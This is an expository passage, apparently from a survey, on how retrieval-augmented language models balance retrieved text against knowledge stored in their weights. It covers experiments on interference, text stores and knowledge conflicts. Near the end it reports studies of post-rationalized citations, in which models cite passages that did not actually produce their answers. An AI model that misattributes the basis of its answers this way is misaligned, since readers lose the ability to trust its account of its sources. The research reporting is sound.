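Irrelevant passages can also make larger models miss questions they could otherwise answer. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) selected questions that each model could answer alone, then added one to four irrelevant documents about the same kind of fact. For example, a question about one person's occupation might come with text about other people's occupations. The questions were multiple-choice, with "unknown" as an option. The table shows how often, in percent, models chose "unknown" on one set of factual questions.

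| Model | Told to combine the text with its own knowledge | Told that the text is insufficient | Told to state its own knowledge first |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 50.4 | 13.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 55.1 | 27.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2, 7 billion weights | 80.6 | 41.8 | 4.6 |

A different instruction brought most of the answers back, so the documents had not erased them. The models apparently handled the task as reading comprehension and drew answers only from the text. OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason before answering, was hardly affected, so this weakness may be less common in current models. The "unknown" option also made it easy to skip a question, and a model without that option might have guessed correctly more often.

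Asking for the model's own knowledge first is impractical when nobody knows whether that knowledge is right. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement*, a 2025 paper, instead describes a way to train a model to keep its own answer when that answer is reliable and the retrieved text is wrong or irrelevant.

A relevant passage can cause the same problem if it supplies only part of the answer. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a question about the shape of the planet where a fictional "Z-man" was born. The passage states that he was born on Earth, but the fact that the Earth is spherical has to come from the model's memory. On biology questions of this type, adding such a passage raised the larger Llama model's share of "unknown" answers from 23.9% to 62.7%, although the model had already shown that it knew the missing fact. In 93.5% of 200 examined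 cases where this model had answered correctly alone but failed with the passage, it relied on the passage and the answer choices and claimed that it lacked the necessary information.

The table lists the failures to expect for different types of question.

| Type of question | Closed-book model | Open-book system |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact about a popular subject | Few failures in large models | An irrelevant passage may spoil a known answer |
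| Simple fact about an obscure subject | A small model may not have stored it, and a large one may not recall it | A dense retriever may confuse the name with a similar one |
| Question worded differently from the source | No search to fail, but the wording may not bring out a stored fact | BM25 may miss the passage |
| Question that needs a particular set of documents | It must recall every fact | A single-vector retriever may miss part of the set |
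| Question that combines a passage with a remembered fact | It lacks the fact in the passage unless training supplied it | The model may ignore what it remembers |
| Question whose answer is not in the collection | It may still recall the answer | The model may say "unknown" or take a wrong answer from a passage |

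## Can an external text store replace knowledge in the weights?

A model that can look facts up doesn't have to memorise them. It could be smaller, and people could correct its facts by editing text instead of retraining it. The open-book systems described so far don't fully replace knowledge in the weights, because they use pretrained models that already held many of the same facts.

### Early language models with a text store

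Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues introduced the nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, in 2020. They ran a finished language model over its training text and recorded two things at every position: the model's vector for the words so far, and the token that came next. When the model predicts a new token, the system finds the recorded positions with the closest vectors and checks which tokens followed them. It then mixes these results with the model's own prediction:

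$$p(y\mid x)=\lambda\,p_{\text{kNN}}(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y\mid x)$$

Here λ sets how much the store influences the final probabilities. The lookup happens at every token and affects only those probabilities. It doesn't change the weights, so it can't remove facts from them.

RETRO, which Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2022, searches a store of up to 2 trillion tokens once for every 64 tokens of text. It retrieves similar blocks, together with the text that followed each one. A small encoder processes these, and extra attention layers use the result to predict the next 64 tokens. With 7.5 billion weights, RETRO predicted text from the Pile, a large and varied collection, about as well as GPT-3, which has more than 20 times as many weights.

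Some of the test text also appeared in the store, which weakens that result as evidence that a store can replace weights. *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues, 2023) found that the gain came largely from tokens shared by the retrieved text and the test text. If a test article quotes a press release and the store contains the release, the model only has to copy the quotation. REALM avoided a similar problem by excluding the passage that each training sentence came from.

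Atlas, also from 2022, searches once per question, like RAG. Izacard, Lewis and colleagues trained a dense retriever and a Fusion-in-Decoder reader together, first on ordinary text and then on questions. With 11 billion weights and only 64 training questions, Atlas answered 42% of Natural Questions correctly, about 3 points more than a closed-book Google model with 540 billion weights. But the reader started from T5, so it began with whatever facts T5 had memorised.

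### How much is a larger store worth?

*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares training text with stored text. The researchers trained models from scratch in six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion weights, on up to 100 billion tokens of filtered web pages. The models follow the design of OLMo-2, an open model family. The stores held up to 20 billion tokens from the same collection, and in the main experiment the models had not been trained on this text. Each smaller store was part of the larger ones, so only the amount of text differed. For each question, an embedding model with 8 billion weights chose five passages to add to the prompt.

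The researchers first fitted a formula for models without a store:

$$P=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+L_0$$

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens, both in billions. *P* is a loss, which is lower the more probable the model finds the text of the right answer. The first two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow, while *L*<sub>0</sub> is the part that neither can remove. A store of *R* billion tokens then lowers the loss to

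$$L=P-\frac{C}{N^{\delta}}\left(\frac{10N}{D}\right)^{\zeta}\log(1+\eta R)$$

The other letters are constants, fitted separately for each of nine benchmarks. On Natural Questions, δ is 0.604 and ζ is 0.258. A model with a tenth of the weights and the same number of training tokens per weight therefore gains about 4 times as much (10<sup>0.604</sup>) from the same store. A model with ten times as many training tokens per weight gains only 0.55 times as much (10<sup>−0.258</sup>).

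The store's size matters much less. With the fitted η of one million, the logarithm is 13.8 for a store of 1 billion tokens and 16.8 for one of 20 billion, so twenty times as much text increases the gain by only 22%. Likewise, in the measurements, a store with one token per weight already provided a median of 91% of the largest gain observed.

The formula predicted the results of left-out training runs with an average error of 6.3%, and of left-out model sizes with an error of 11%, but it is unreliable for very small stores. On every benchmark, η reached the highest value the researchers allowed, so their data don't establish how small a store can be before it stops helping. Taken literally, the formula implies that a store of one million tokens, roughly ten novels, provides half the gain of a store a thousand times larger.

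Part of the early gain may come from related text rather than from finding the answer. When Singh and colleagues read the passages retrieved for factual questions, they found that many were on the right topic but didn't clearly contain the answer. Sometimes a single detail helped. For example, when asked when someone was last on the moon, a model changed its answer from "200 years ago" to 1972 after it was given text about the Apollo programme.

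Which models seem to benefit most also depends on the measure. On seven of the nine benchmarks, the probability of the right answer rose more for smaller and less-trained models. Accuracy rose more for larger and more heavily trained models on all six multiple-choice benchmarks where the researchers could fit the formula. A passage about the solar system, for example, might make every planet's name more probable, but a small model will still answer wrongly if a wrong planet remains more probable than the right one. Larger models were evidently better at using the passages to tell the options apart.

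The accuracy results provide little evidence about open-domain questions. Exact-match accuracy on Natural Questions and SimpleQA hardly varied across the experiments, so the researchers couldn't fit the formula to it. The six remaining benchmarks mostly test school science and common sense.

The fits also estimate how much text in the store it takes to match a given amount of training text. Once a model had trained on about five tokens per weight, a token in the store lowered the loss more than another training token would have. By then the possible improvement could be small, and it had largely levelled off in the 3-billion-weight models.

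Stored text also requires computation and disk space that the exchange rate doesn't include. Producing the vectors for the largest store tested with the smallest model took about 12 times as much computation as pretraining that model. For the largest model, which had a much bigger store, it took about a quarter as much as pretraining. The text and compressed vectors for 20 billion tokens take up to 84 gigabytes, while the weights of a 3-billion-weight model take about 6 gigabytes at two bytes each.

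### Looking up text from the training data

Retrieval can correct a model's answer even when the model has already trained on the retrieved text. Singh and colleagues tested models of 728 million to 3 billion weights with stores built from the same text that the models had trained on. These stores gave 72 to 92% of the gain that new text gave. The extra benefit of new text was largest in lightly trained models and generally approached zero as the number of training tokens per weight increased.

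A gain from retrieval therefore doesn't prove that the fact was absent from training. The model may have been trained on the fact without storing it, or stored it but failed to recall it from the question, as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro often did in tests by Calderon and colleagues. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations, because it compares average gains from retrieval without checking whether the weights had stored particular facts.

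Adding a store to a finished model is a poor way to find out whether the store can replace the knowledge in its weights. A better test is to keep the facts out of the weights during training and see what the model can still do.

### Moving facts into a store during pretraining

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, did this by changing which words the model learns to predict. GPT-4o marked facts in 1,000 documents, and a smaller model learned from these examples to mark the rest of a 3-billion-token Wikipedia collection. This produced a database of 54.6 million facts, each consisting of a subject, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, date of birth and 15 August 1769.

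In the training text, a database request and its returned value come just before the words that state the fact. The loss excludes the returned value, so training doesn't teach the model to predict it from memory. The model learns to write the request and then use the value in its sentence. REALM's salient span masking does nearly the opposite by selecting names and dates as the words to predict.

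*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the written request with a vector. When the model produces a special marker, its internal vector at that point becomes the query, and the system inserts the stored piece of text with the closest vector. The training resembles DPR's. It treats questions about the same facts as correct matches and questions about other facts in the batch as incorrect ones. The Wikipedia store holds about 240 million short pieces of text, each linked to its source document.

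The table compares models with 360 million weights trained on about 90 billion tokens, mostly from educational web pages. The PopQA scores cover only its questions about rarely visited subjects. In T-REx, the model completes a factual statement. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Ordinary model | Model with a store | Same model, store switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
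| PopQA | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| T-REx | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |

The score of 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified is about level with GPT-4o mini's and above Claude Sonnet 4.5's on the benchmark's public leaderboard. The network is too small to have memorised its store. *KARLA* (2026), a paper on connecting language models to databases, cites a limit of about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that limit, 360 million weights could hold about 720 million bits, or 3 bits for each of the store's 240 million pieces of text, whereas recording just a day of the year takes more than 8 bits.

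Switching the store off shows how much the model depends on it, but comparing the resulting score with an ordinary model's better shows how much knowledge has left the weights. Without its store, the model still achieved half the ordinary model's score on TriviaQA, two-thirds of it on T-REx and nearly all of it on PopQA. Some of the correct answers are probably guesses, since a person's name often suggests a nationality, for example, but others must come from facts still in the weights. Similarly, the earlier database model scored 38.5% on T-REx without its database, compared with 52.0% for an ordinary model. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves some knowledge in the weights.

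Removing facts in pretraining isn't always the best way to improve answer accuracy. When Feldman and colleagues put four BM25 passages into the ordinary model's prompt, it scored 42.5% on TriviaQA and 86.4% on T-REx, well above the model with the built-in store. It did worse on PopQA (33.9%) and SimpleQA Verified (15.3%), where the subjects are more obscure or the questions harder. When the model with the store was also given the passages, it had the best results on PopQA and SimpleQA Verified. It matched a similar model trained on far more text on T-REx, but scored lower than that model on TriviaQA.

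The clearer advantage is control over what the model can state. The researchers added facts about fictional authors to the store, then deleted the entries for some of them. On questions about the deleted authors, a statistical test could not distinguish the model from one that had never trained on them, and its other abilities didn't suffer. A common method of removing facts by changing the weights made a comparable model worse at other questions.

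Leaving facts out of training had little effect on general language ability. On five tests of language understanding and common sense, the model with the store averaged 55.1% and the ordinary model 55.0%. When both were trained only on Wikipedia, the model with the store averaged 40.6% and the ordinary model 41.8%.

### Training on text without names

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, used a program to replace the names of people, places, organisations and other things in the training text with labels such as PERSON74. A label stays the same within a document but has no fixed meaning across documents. A sentence saying that PERSON74 was born in a labelled city teaches a model how people write about births, but not where any real person was born. The program left dates and numbers in the text and missed an estimated 10 to 13% of the names.

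The researchers trained each model twice, once on the original text and once with the names removed, and then fine-tuned both for each test. For a model with 3 billion weights, removing the names lowered closed-book accuracy on LAMA, a set of factual statements to complete, from 40.3% to 3.8%.

The drop probably overstates how much knowledge was missing, because the program also removed the names from the test questions. No model can say where PERSON74 was born without a text about PERSON74, whatever its weights contain. In a separate comparison, the paper lists the same closed-book average, 2.9%, with and without names in the questions. This would mean that removing the names from the questions didn't add to the drop, but it isn't clear whether the researchers repeated the closed-book test, because the paper discusses only the comparison's results for models given evidence.

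Facts are also hard to remove once a model has learned them. Continuing an ordinary model's pretraining on text without names lowered its closed-book average only from 34.1% to 28.5%.

The models without names did better when given evidence. The next table shows results for a model with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 10 billion tokens and given five BM25 passages per question. The scores are percentages, and FEVER is a set of claims to check against Wikipedia.

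| Test | Ordinary model | Trained without names | Declined to answer, ordinary | Declined to answer, without names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 35.7 | 44.9 | 11 | 19 |
| TriviaQA | 52.8 | 63.4 | 10 | 17 |
| FEVER | 79.6 | 84.2 | 13 | 20 |

Cohen and colleagues attribute the improvement to greater reliance on evidence. When they let the models choose whether to search, the share of unsupported answers on Natural Questions also fell, from 21.5% to 13.2%.

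But the labels themselves may explain part of the gain. If PERSON74 appears in both the question and a passage, the model can match the two exactly, and a label that marks a place is an obvious candidate answer to a "where" question. In another test on FEVER, putting the real names back lowered the score of a model trained without them from 93.8 to 89.6. A model trained on text with names swapped for others of the same type scored only 38.1% on Natural Questions. This rules out a general benefit from disturbing the training text, but not a benefit from the labels, because swapped names are still ordinary names.

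This training leaves the model with little knowledge in its weights, so Cohen and colleagues expect an ordinary model to do better when retrieval fails or good text isn't available. Basic language skills seem to survive, as the model averages 65.8% on a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 64.4% for the ordinary model.

### Which knowledge leaves the weights?

Researchers have had the most success moving facts about named subjects, such as birth dates, places and occupations, out of the weights and into an external store. These facts are easy to mark in text and to store as short entries. Knowing them also rarely helps a model with anything else, so it loses little by not memorising them.

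General knowledge is different, because a model needs some of it even to look something up. Requesting Napoleon's date of birth requires the knowledge that Napoleon was a person and that people have birth dates. Zhao and colleagues deliberately leave this kind of knowledge in the weights. They also say it is unclear how to store knowledge that doesn't fit the form of subject, relation and value. An explanation of why an alliance collapsed, for instance, has no single value to look up.

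In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) used training to separate rare knowledge from common knowledge. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents into nested groups by topic and gave each group its own block of feed-forward weights. For each question, the system fetches the blocks for the closest topics and adds them to a small main model. During training, every document changes the main model, but only related documents change a given block, so unrelated text is less likely to overwrite a rare fact.

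With these blocks, a main model of 1.4 billion weights gave the right atomic number for 83% of the elements that its training text mentioned least, compared with 17% for the ordinary model. The researchers then replaced the fetched blocks with one general-purpose block of the same size. In a model with 410 million weights, the average score fell from 45.9% to 41.8% on tests of specific knowledge, but only from 56.1% to 55.5% on tests of common knowledge and reading. The blocks held most of the rare facts, while the main model held the common knowledge. The blocks are still weights, however, so people can't read or correct their facts as they can in a text store.

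In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe DeepSeek's Engram, which adds a table of learned vectors to the network. Each vector represents a sequence of two or three tokens, which is more basic than a fact. The network uses the latest tokens to find the matching vectors directly, without a search. The researchers kept the total number of weights fixed and varied how many went into the table. Results were best when the table took 20 to 25% of the weights that the model doesn't use for every token, and got worse when it took much more. They conclude that memory cannot replace computation in such a model.

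In a model with 27 billion weights, the table raised the score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 50.9% to 55.9%. Scores rose less on two tests of factual recall, from 48.8% to 50.7% on TriviaQA and from 19.2% to 19.4% on PopQA. A table that mainly stored facts should have helped more with these two tests. The researchers think the table mainly saves the early layers from piecing together familiar phrases. An ordinary model may need about six layers to recognise "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one person, and a lookup leaves those layers free for other work.

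Text stores have not replaced the model's own calculation or reasoning either. Singh and colleagues found that retrieval made almost no difference on school mathematics problems, which usually state all the necessary facts. The retrieved passages were often worksheets, forum posts or product listings. Even a useful passage could supply only a detail such as the number of pints in a gallon, and the model still had to work out the steps.

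The evidence for moving facts into readable text also comes from very small models. The largest that Feldman and colleagues pretrained this way has 360 million weights, and they leave larger models to future work. Larger models can memorise far more, so a store would improve their accuracy less, but being able to edit or delete a fact could be just as useful at that scale.

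## How can one tell whether an answer came from a passage or from the weights?

A system that answers "pound" to a question about British money may have read the word in a passage, recalled it from training, or both, and the answer looks the same in each case. To find out which happened, researchers change something, such as the passages, the store or the activity inside the network, and see whether the answer changes.

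Removing a source to see whether the answer changes works badly when the passage and the weights hold the same answer. If either is enough on its own, the answer stays the same when one is removed, even if the model had relied on it. Experiments that make the two disagree avoid this problem, but they only show which source the model follows when they conflict, and it may behave differently when they agree.

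Removing the passages is the easiest test but gives the weakest evidence. Altering the network's activity gives the most direct evidence, but researchers can do this only with models whose weights they can inspect.

### Removing the passages

If a model answers a question wrongly without passages and correctly with them, the passages probably made the difference. Researchers often use this test to choose their questions. *Where's Waldo?* (2026), a study of conflicting documents in different languages, kept a question for a given model only if it concerned something newer than the model's reported training data and the model got it wrong without documents, both in English and in the document's original language. On average, 23.8% of the questions remained.

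Even if a model answers a question wrongly without a passage and correctly with one, the passage may only have helped it recall the answer. In the tests by Calderon and colleagues, a hundred words of Wikipedia text that didn't contain the answer often helped a model produce a fact that it couldn't recall from the question alone. If the model is right both times, its weights can evidently supply the answer, but it may still have copied the answer from the passage when it had one.

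Another version of the test replaces the passages with random ones. Krishna and colleagues did this in 2021 with a system that writes long answers. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) reports that the system performed about as well as before. That suggests the retrieved text had contributed little, or that the scoring was too crude to detect its contribution. Using random passages can also give a different result from removing the passages, because irrelevant passages can suppress an answer that a model would give without any.

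### Looking for the answer in the passages

Lewis and colleagues found that RAG correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions examples for which none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer. A reader that copies spans would have scored zero on these questions, so RAG must have recalled the answers, worked them out from clues in the passages, or guessed.

Much of the 11.8% may come from answers that RAG memorised during fine-tuning rather than from pretraining text. About a third of the test questions repeat training questions, and BART alone does far better on those than on new ones.

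Finding the answer in a passage is less informative than not finding it. The answer may be there by accident, like the "seven" in the passage about state food taxes, and the model may have been able to give it without the passage. The check is useless for DPR's reader, since every answer it gives is a span from a passage.

### Swapping the store

Lewis and colleagues also changed RAG's document index without changing its weights. They listed 82 world leadership posts that changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, then asked RAG questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" using a Wikipedia index from each date. The table shows how often RAG named the 2016 and 2018 leaders.

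| | 2016 Wikipedia | 2018 Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Leader in 2016 | 70% | 12% |
| Leader in 2018 | 4% | 68% |

The weights were the same in both runs, so the difference in the answers must come from the text. This is stronger evidence than removing the passages would give, because the model performs the same task each time and only the facts in the store differ.

RAG's mismatched answers don't necessarily come from the weights. It named about ten outdated leaders with the 2018 Wikipedia and three future ones with the 2016 version. The difference may arise because the 2018 version still names many former leaders, while the 2016 version could hardly list someone who took office later.

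The experiment covers only one kind of question, and it can't identify the source of a fact that is the same in both indexes. If RAG names the capital of Peru correctly with either index, the answer could have come from the retrieved text or from the weights.

### Putting a false answer in the passage

Longpre and colleagues could also test facts that don't change over time, because they edited the passages themselves. For questions whose answer was a name, a date or a number, they replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with another of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

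They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. If it gives the original answer in a share *p<sub>o</sub>* of the cases and the substitute in a share *p<sub>s</sub>*, the memorization ratio is

$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

A model that gives the original answer to 20 of 100 questions, the substitute to 50 and something else to 30 has a ratio of 20/(20 + 50), or 0.29. The ratio leaves out the 30 other answers.

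The main model was a T5 reader fine-tuned on Natural Questions with DPR's top passage for each question. It kept the original answer up to 20% of the time, and a version trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75% of the time. Both often gave a third answer, which matched neither the original nor the altered passage. For example, the name of the restaurant chain El Pollo Loco means "the crazy chicken", and the altered passage gave its meaning as "Chile", but the model answered "the oiled bird". In a sample of 40 third answers, nearly half were inventions like this one. A contradiction can therefore disrupt how a model reads the passage, as well as forcing a choice between the passage and the weights.

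Memorisation was strongest for questions the model had trained on. In one set of results, the ratio was 29.5% on training questions and only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared in training. Most of what competed with the passage had apparently entered the weights during fine-tuning. Two other factors also increased the ratio:

- **Model size.** On familiar questions, it rose from under 15% for a T5 with 60 million weights to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.
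- **Poor retrieval during training.** A reader that often receives useless passages learns to rely on them less, much as REALM's reader does in its cold-start problem.

Adding altered passages to the training data almost eliminated the effect. The ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%, and accuracy on ordinary questions with unfamiliar answers rose by 7.1 points. A reader that copies spans hardly ever gave the original answer, as expected, but it chose another wrong span at least 15% of the time.

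### What decides which source wins?

Whether a model follows a passage depends heavily on how plausible the passage is. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a date or number with a name, so that the passage made no sense, the model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. Even the ordinary substitutions were a little clumsy, and human judges found 84% of them fluent, compared with 98% of the unaltered passages. In 2024, Xie and colleagues instead had a language model write fluent false passages, which models followed about 96% of the time, according to Jeripity Venkata.

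The number of passages that agree also matters. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) varied the share of a reader's passages that carried the false answer. The table gives exact match scores on Natural Questions items whose answers were not in the training set.

| Passages altered | Original answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67.4 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 45.5 | 27.5 |
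| 75% | 21.9 | 48.8 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 68.1 |

When every passage was false, the reader never gave the original answer. When only some were false, it tended to follow the majority but still favoured the original answer if the passages were evenly split. Its weights may have stored some of the answers, or the unaltered passages may have read better.

Jeripity Venkata argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that studies disagree partly because they ask the question in different ways. The experiment used 450 PopQA questions, split equally among obscure, moderately known and well-known subjects, as measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages. For each question, a program wrote one confident false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. Five models answered under several conditions, in a total of 9,970 calls.

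In the simplest condition, the model saw the false sentence and then the question. In another, it first answered without the false sentence, then received a message saying that a new source disagreed. In a further test on 100 of the questions, the prompt instructed the model to answer from its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer, in percent.

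| Model | Sentence alone, obscure | Sentence alone, well-known | After own answer, obscure | After own answer, well-known | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

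When given only the sentence, most models followed it almost every time, however famous the subject. Llama followed it less often, partly because some sentences were absurd. One named John Farrow, who died decades before the series began, as the director of *Breaking Bad*.

Certainty mattered once a model had given an answer, except for Gemini, where the difference was too small to be reliable. But the answer had to be part of the conversation. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 84.0% of the time overall when its earlier answer was in the conversation, compared with 98.2% when the prompt only reported that answer.

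The instruction had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer every time. When told to favour its own knowledge, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer only 6.1% of the time, even though the same false sentence was still present. Gemini, which otherwise almost always gave the false answer, could also avoid it when told to. A conflict test therefore measures a model together with its prompt, and the result may not hold under another instruction.

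Without any document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the 450 questions correctly, so these figures include many questions where the sentence had no correct answer to overturn. But this doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer so often. On questions it had answered correctly without a document, it still did so 98.2% of the time when the prompt reminded it of its own answer. The rate for Llama was 56.6%.

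### Conflicts with real documents

A single invented sentence does not represent well what a search returns. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, reversed the usual design. They collected questions that a model answered wrongly without a passage, then gave it a genuine passage containing the right answer. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla had caught malaria in 1873, while the passage said he had cholera.

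Three open models from 2023 kept their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases across six question sets. Misreading was much more common. The smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion weights, switched to the right answer 77.0% of the time on average and to a different wrong one 21.3% of the time.

A model was more likely to keep a wrong answer if that answer also appeared in the passage. When asked who was the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show, one model answered "Beyoncé", and it kept that answer when given a passage that named Coldplay as the main act and Beyoncé as a guest. Kortukov and colleagues then added the model's wrong answer to the prompt after the words "Unrelated text". On Natural Questions, this raised the share of wrong answers that the Llama model kept from 1.4% to 12.5%. The weights can thus affect which answer a model gives even when the answer seems to come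 from the passage.

These models adopted the document's answer more readily than the T5 readers did, but the two experiments differ in more than the documents. The T5 readers had trained on many of the questions and had the right answers stored in their weights, whereas Kortukov and colleagues chose questions that their models got wrong, so those models' weights probably stored the facts weakly or not at all.

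One test is to put guidance that was once correct but is now outdated in the prompt and see whether the model's answer changes. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform rules where guidance had been reversed, such as treatments that official advice no longer recommends. They considered only questions that a model answered correctly without a document. When the prompt included an outdated recommendation but no instruction to trust it, a Llama model changed 30% of its medical answers from right to wrong, and a Qwen model changed 37%. When told to follow the document, they changed 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5 changed 74 of 83 correct medical answers to wrong ones.

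The recommendations came from official sources, but each appeared as one line in a fixed format, without the rest of the document. A full page might contain signs of its age that would make a model less likely to follow it, or a detailed argument that would make the model more likely to follow it.

Augenstein (2025) reports in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, an overview of her group's research, that contradictions of this kind are rare in text retrieved by real searches. Artificial test sets also exaggerate how often models reject a passage. Invented conflicts are therefore useful for testing whether a passage can override the weights, or the reverse, but poor for estimating how often either happens in use.

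Present evidence suggests that current models usually follow a relevant passage unless prompted otherwise. When a passage and the weights support the same answer, a different passage would therefore probably have changed the answer. But the model might have given the same answer without any passage, so it makes little sense to name either one as the only source.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers with access to the weights can run a model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copy an internal vector from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes to match. Ahmed and colleagues did this with pairs of prompts that contained the same old recommendation but asked about different dates, one before it lapsed and one after. The model had to choose between the old answer and the current one.

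Swapping the vectors at the date of the question shifted the preference towards the other prompt's answer by 23.1 points in a Qwen model with 72 billion weights and by 7.8 points in a Llama model with 70 billion. The points are units of the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, so a shift of 7.8 multiplies the odds by about 2,500. As a control, the researchers swapped the vectors at the date of the document, which was the same in both prompts, and the preference moved by less than 0.05 points.

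This shows directly that one piece of the prompt shaped the answer, and does so more precisely than comparing finished answers can. However, the result comes from at most 20 questions per model, each with two fixed options, and the same parts of the network may not be responsible when a model writes freely.

Checking which attention heads are active may not reliably show whether an answer came from a passage or from the weights. Earlier research found heads that favoured one source or the other, but *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites later findings that such heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly, so altering a single head may not steer a model reliably.

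Different tracing methods can also disagree. Augenstein describes a comparison in which methods that look for the most influential training examples and methods that look for the most important neurons pointed to different knowledge behind the same prediction. The researchers could also remove most of the neurons they studied without much effect on the model's output, so a trace that ends at a few neurons may miss much of the computation.

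### Why a citation is not proof

Many systems cite a passage to support each sentence of an answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls such a citation correct if the passage supports the sentence, and faithful only if the passage also helped cause the model to write that sentence.

If a model says that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that states this, the citation is correct. But it is unfaithful if the model recalled the answer and then looked for a matching document, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The reader sees the same text either way. A model that matches words carelessly might even cite a document about Berlin's nightlife for this answer.

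In one experiment, researchers used Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights trained to write cited answers. They took short phrases that the model had supported with a citation, added each phrase to the end of another document, and ran the model again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, and 57% of the time if it was relevant but had not been cited in the first answer.

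They had no control run without the added phrase, but Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran one on a smaller model, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Without the phrase, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

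This happened with 14.0% of cited sentences on Natural Questions and 2.9% on a collection based on web pages. The rate was zero without the four words. Other researchers had trained three versions of the model to search and answer correctly, but these did no better, probably because their training rewarded the answer and not the citation.

The control also showed that counting citations anywhere in the answer can be misleading. When Khan and Bhuyan added the words to a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, the model cited that passage somewhere in 79% to 90% of the new answers. Without the added words, it did so every time, so the high figure came from how they chose the passages.

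These experiments show that a citation can change while the answer stays the same. They don't show that the answer came from the weights, since the model may well have taken Ledger's name from the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the altered passage does contain the words of the answer, so a model told to cite its passages could be following instructions when it cites that one.

Experiments on a model's internal vectors support the view that citing and answering are partly separate. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave a Llama model with 8 billion weights a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that answered it and once with an irrelevant one. They copied vectors between the two runs and found that the decision to cite depended heavily on whether the name in the question, here Uganda, also appeared in the document. The vector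 for the answer was not among those that most affected the decision.

They could also change the citations without much effect on the answers. Slightly strengthening the parts of the network involved restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening them removed 9 of 13 unjustified ones. The documents were single short sentences, so matching names may matter less when a model cites long documents.

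### One answer from two sources

RAG's quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway shows how a single sentence can draw on both sources. RAG-Token calculates the probability of each token with each passage separately, so it is possible to work backwards and ask which passage best explains a given token:

$$p(z\mid x,y_{1:i})=\frac{p(z\mid x)\,p(y_i\mid x,z,y_{1:i-1})}{\sum_{z'}p(z'\mid x)\,p(y_i\mid x,z',y_{1:i-1})}$$

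Suppose two passages have equal retrieval probabilities and only the second mentions *The Sun Also Rises*. If the token "Sun" has a probability of 0.1 with the first passage and 0.6 with the second, the second passage's share is 0.6/0.7, or 86%. If a later token of the title has probabilities of 0.90 and 0.95, the share falls to 51%, because the token is almost certain with either passage.

Lewis and colleagues found this pattern in the real clue, where the passages' shares evened out after the first token of each title. That doesn't prove that the rest of each title came from the weights, since all the passages might have helped equally.

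But BART could complete both titles from their beginnings without any passages. The passages seem to have determined which books RAG mentioned, while the weights could supply the rest of each title.

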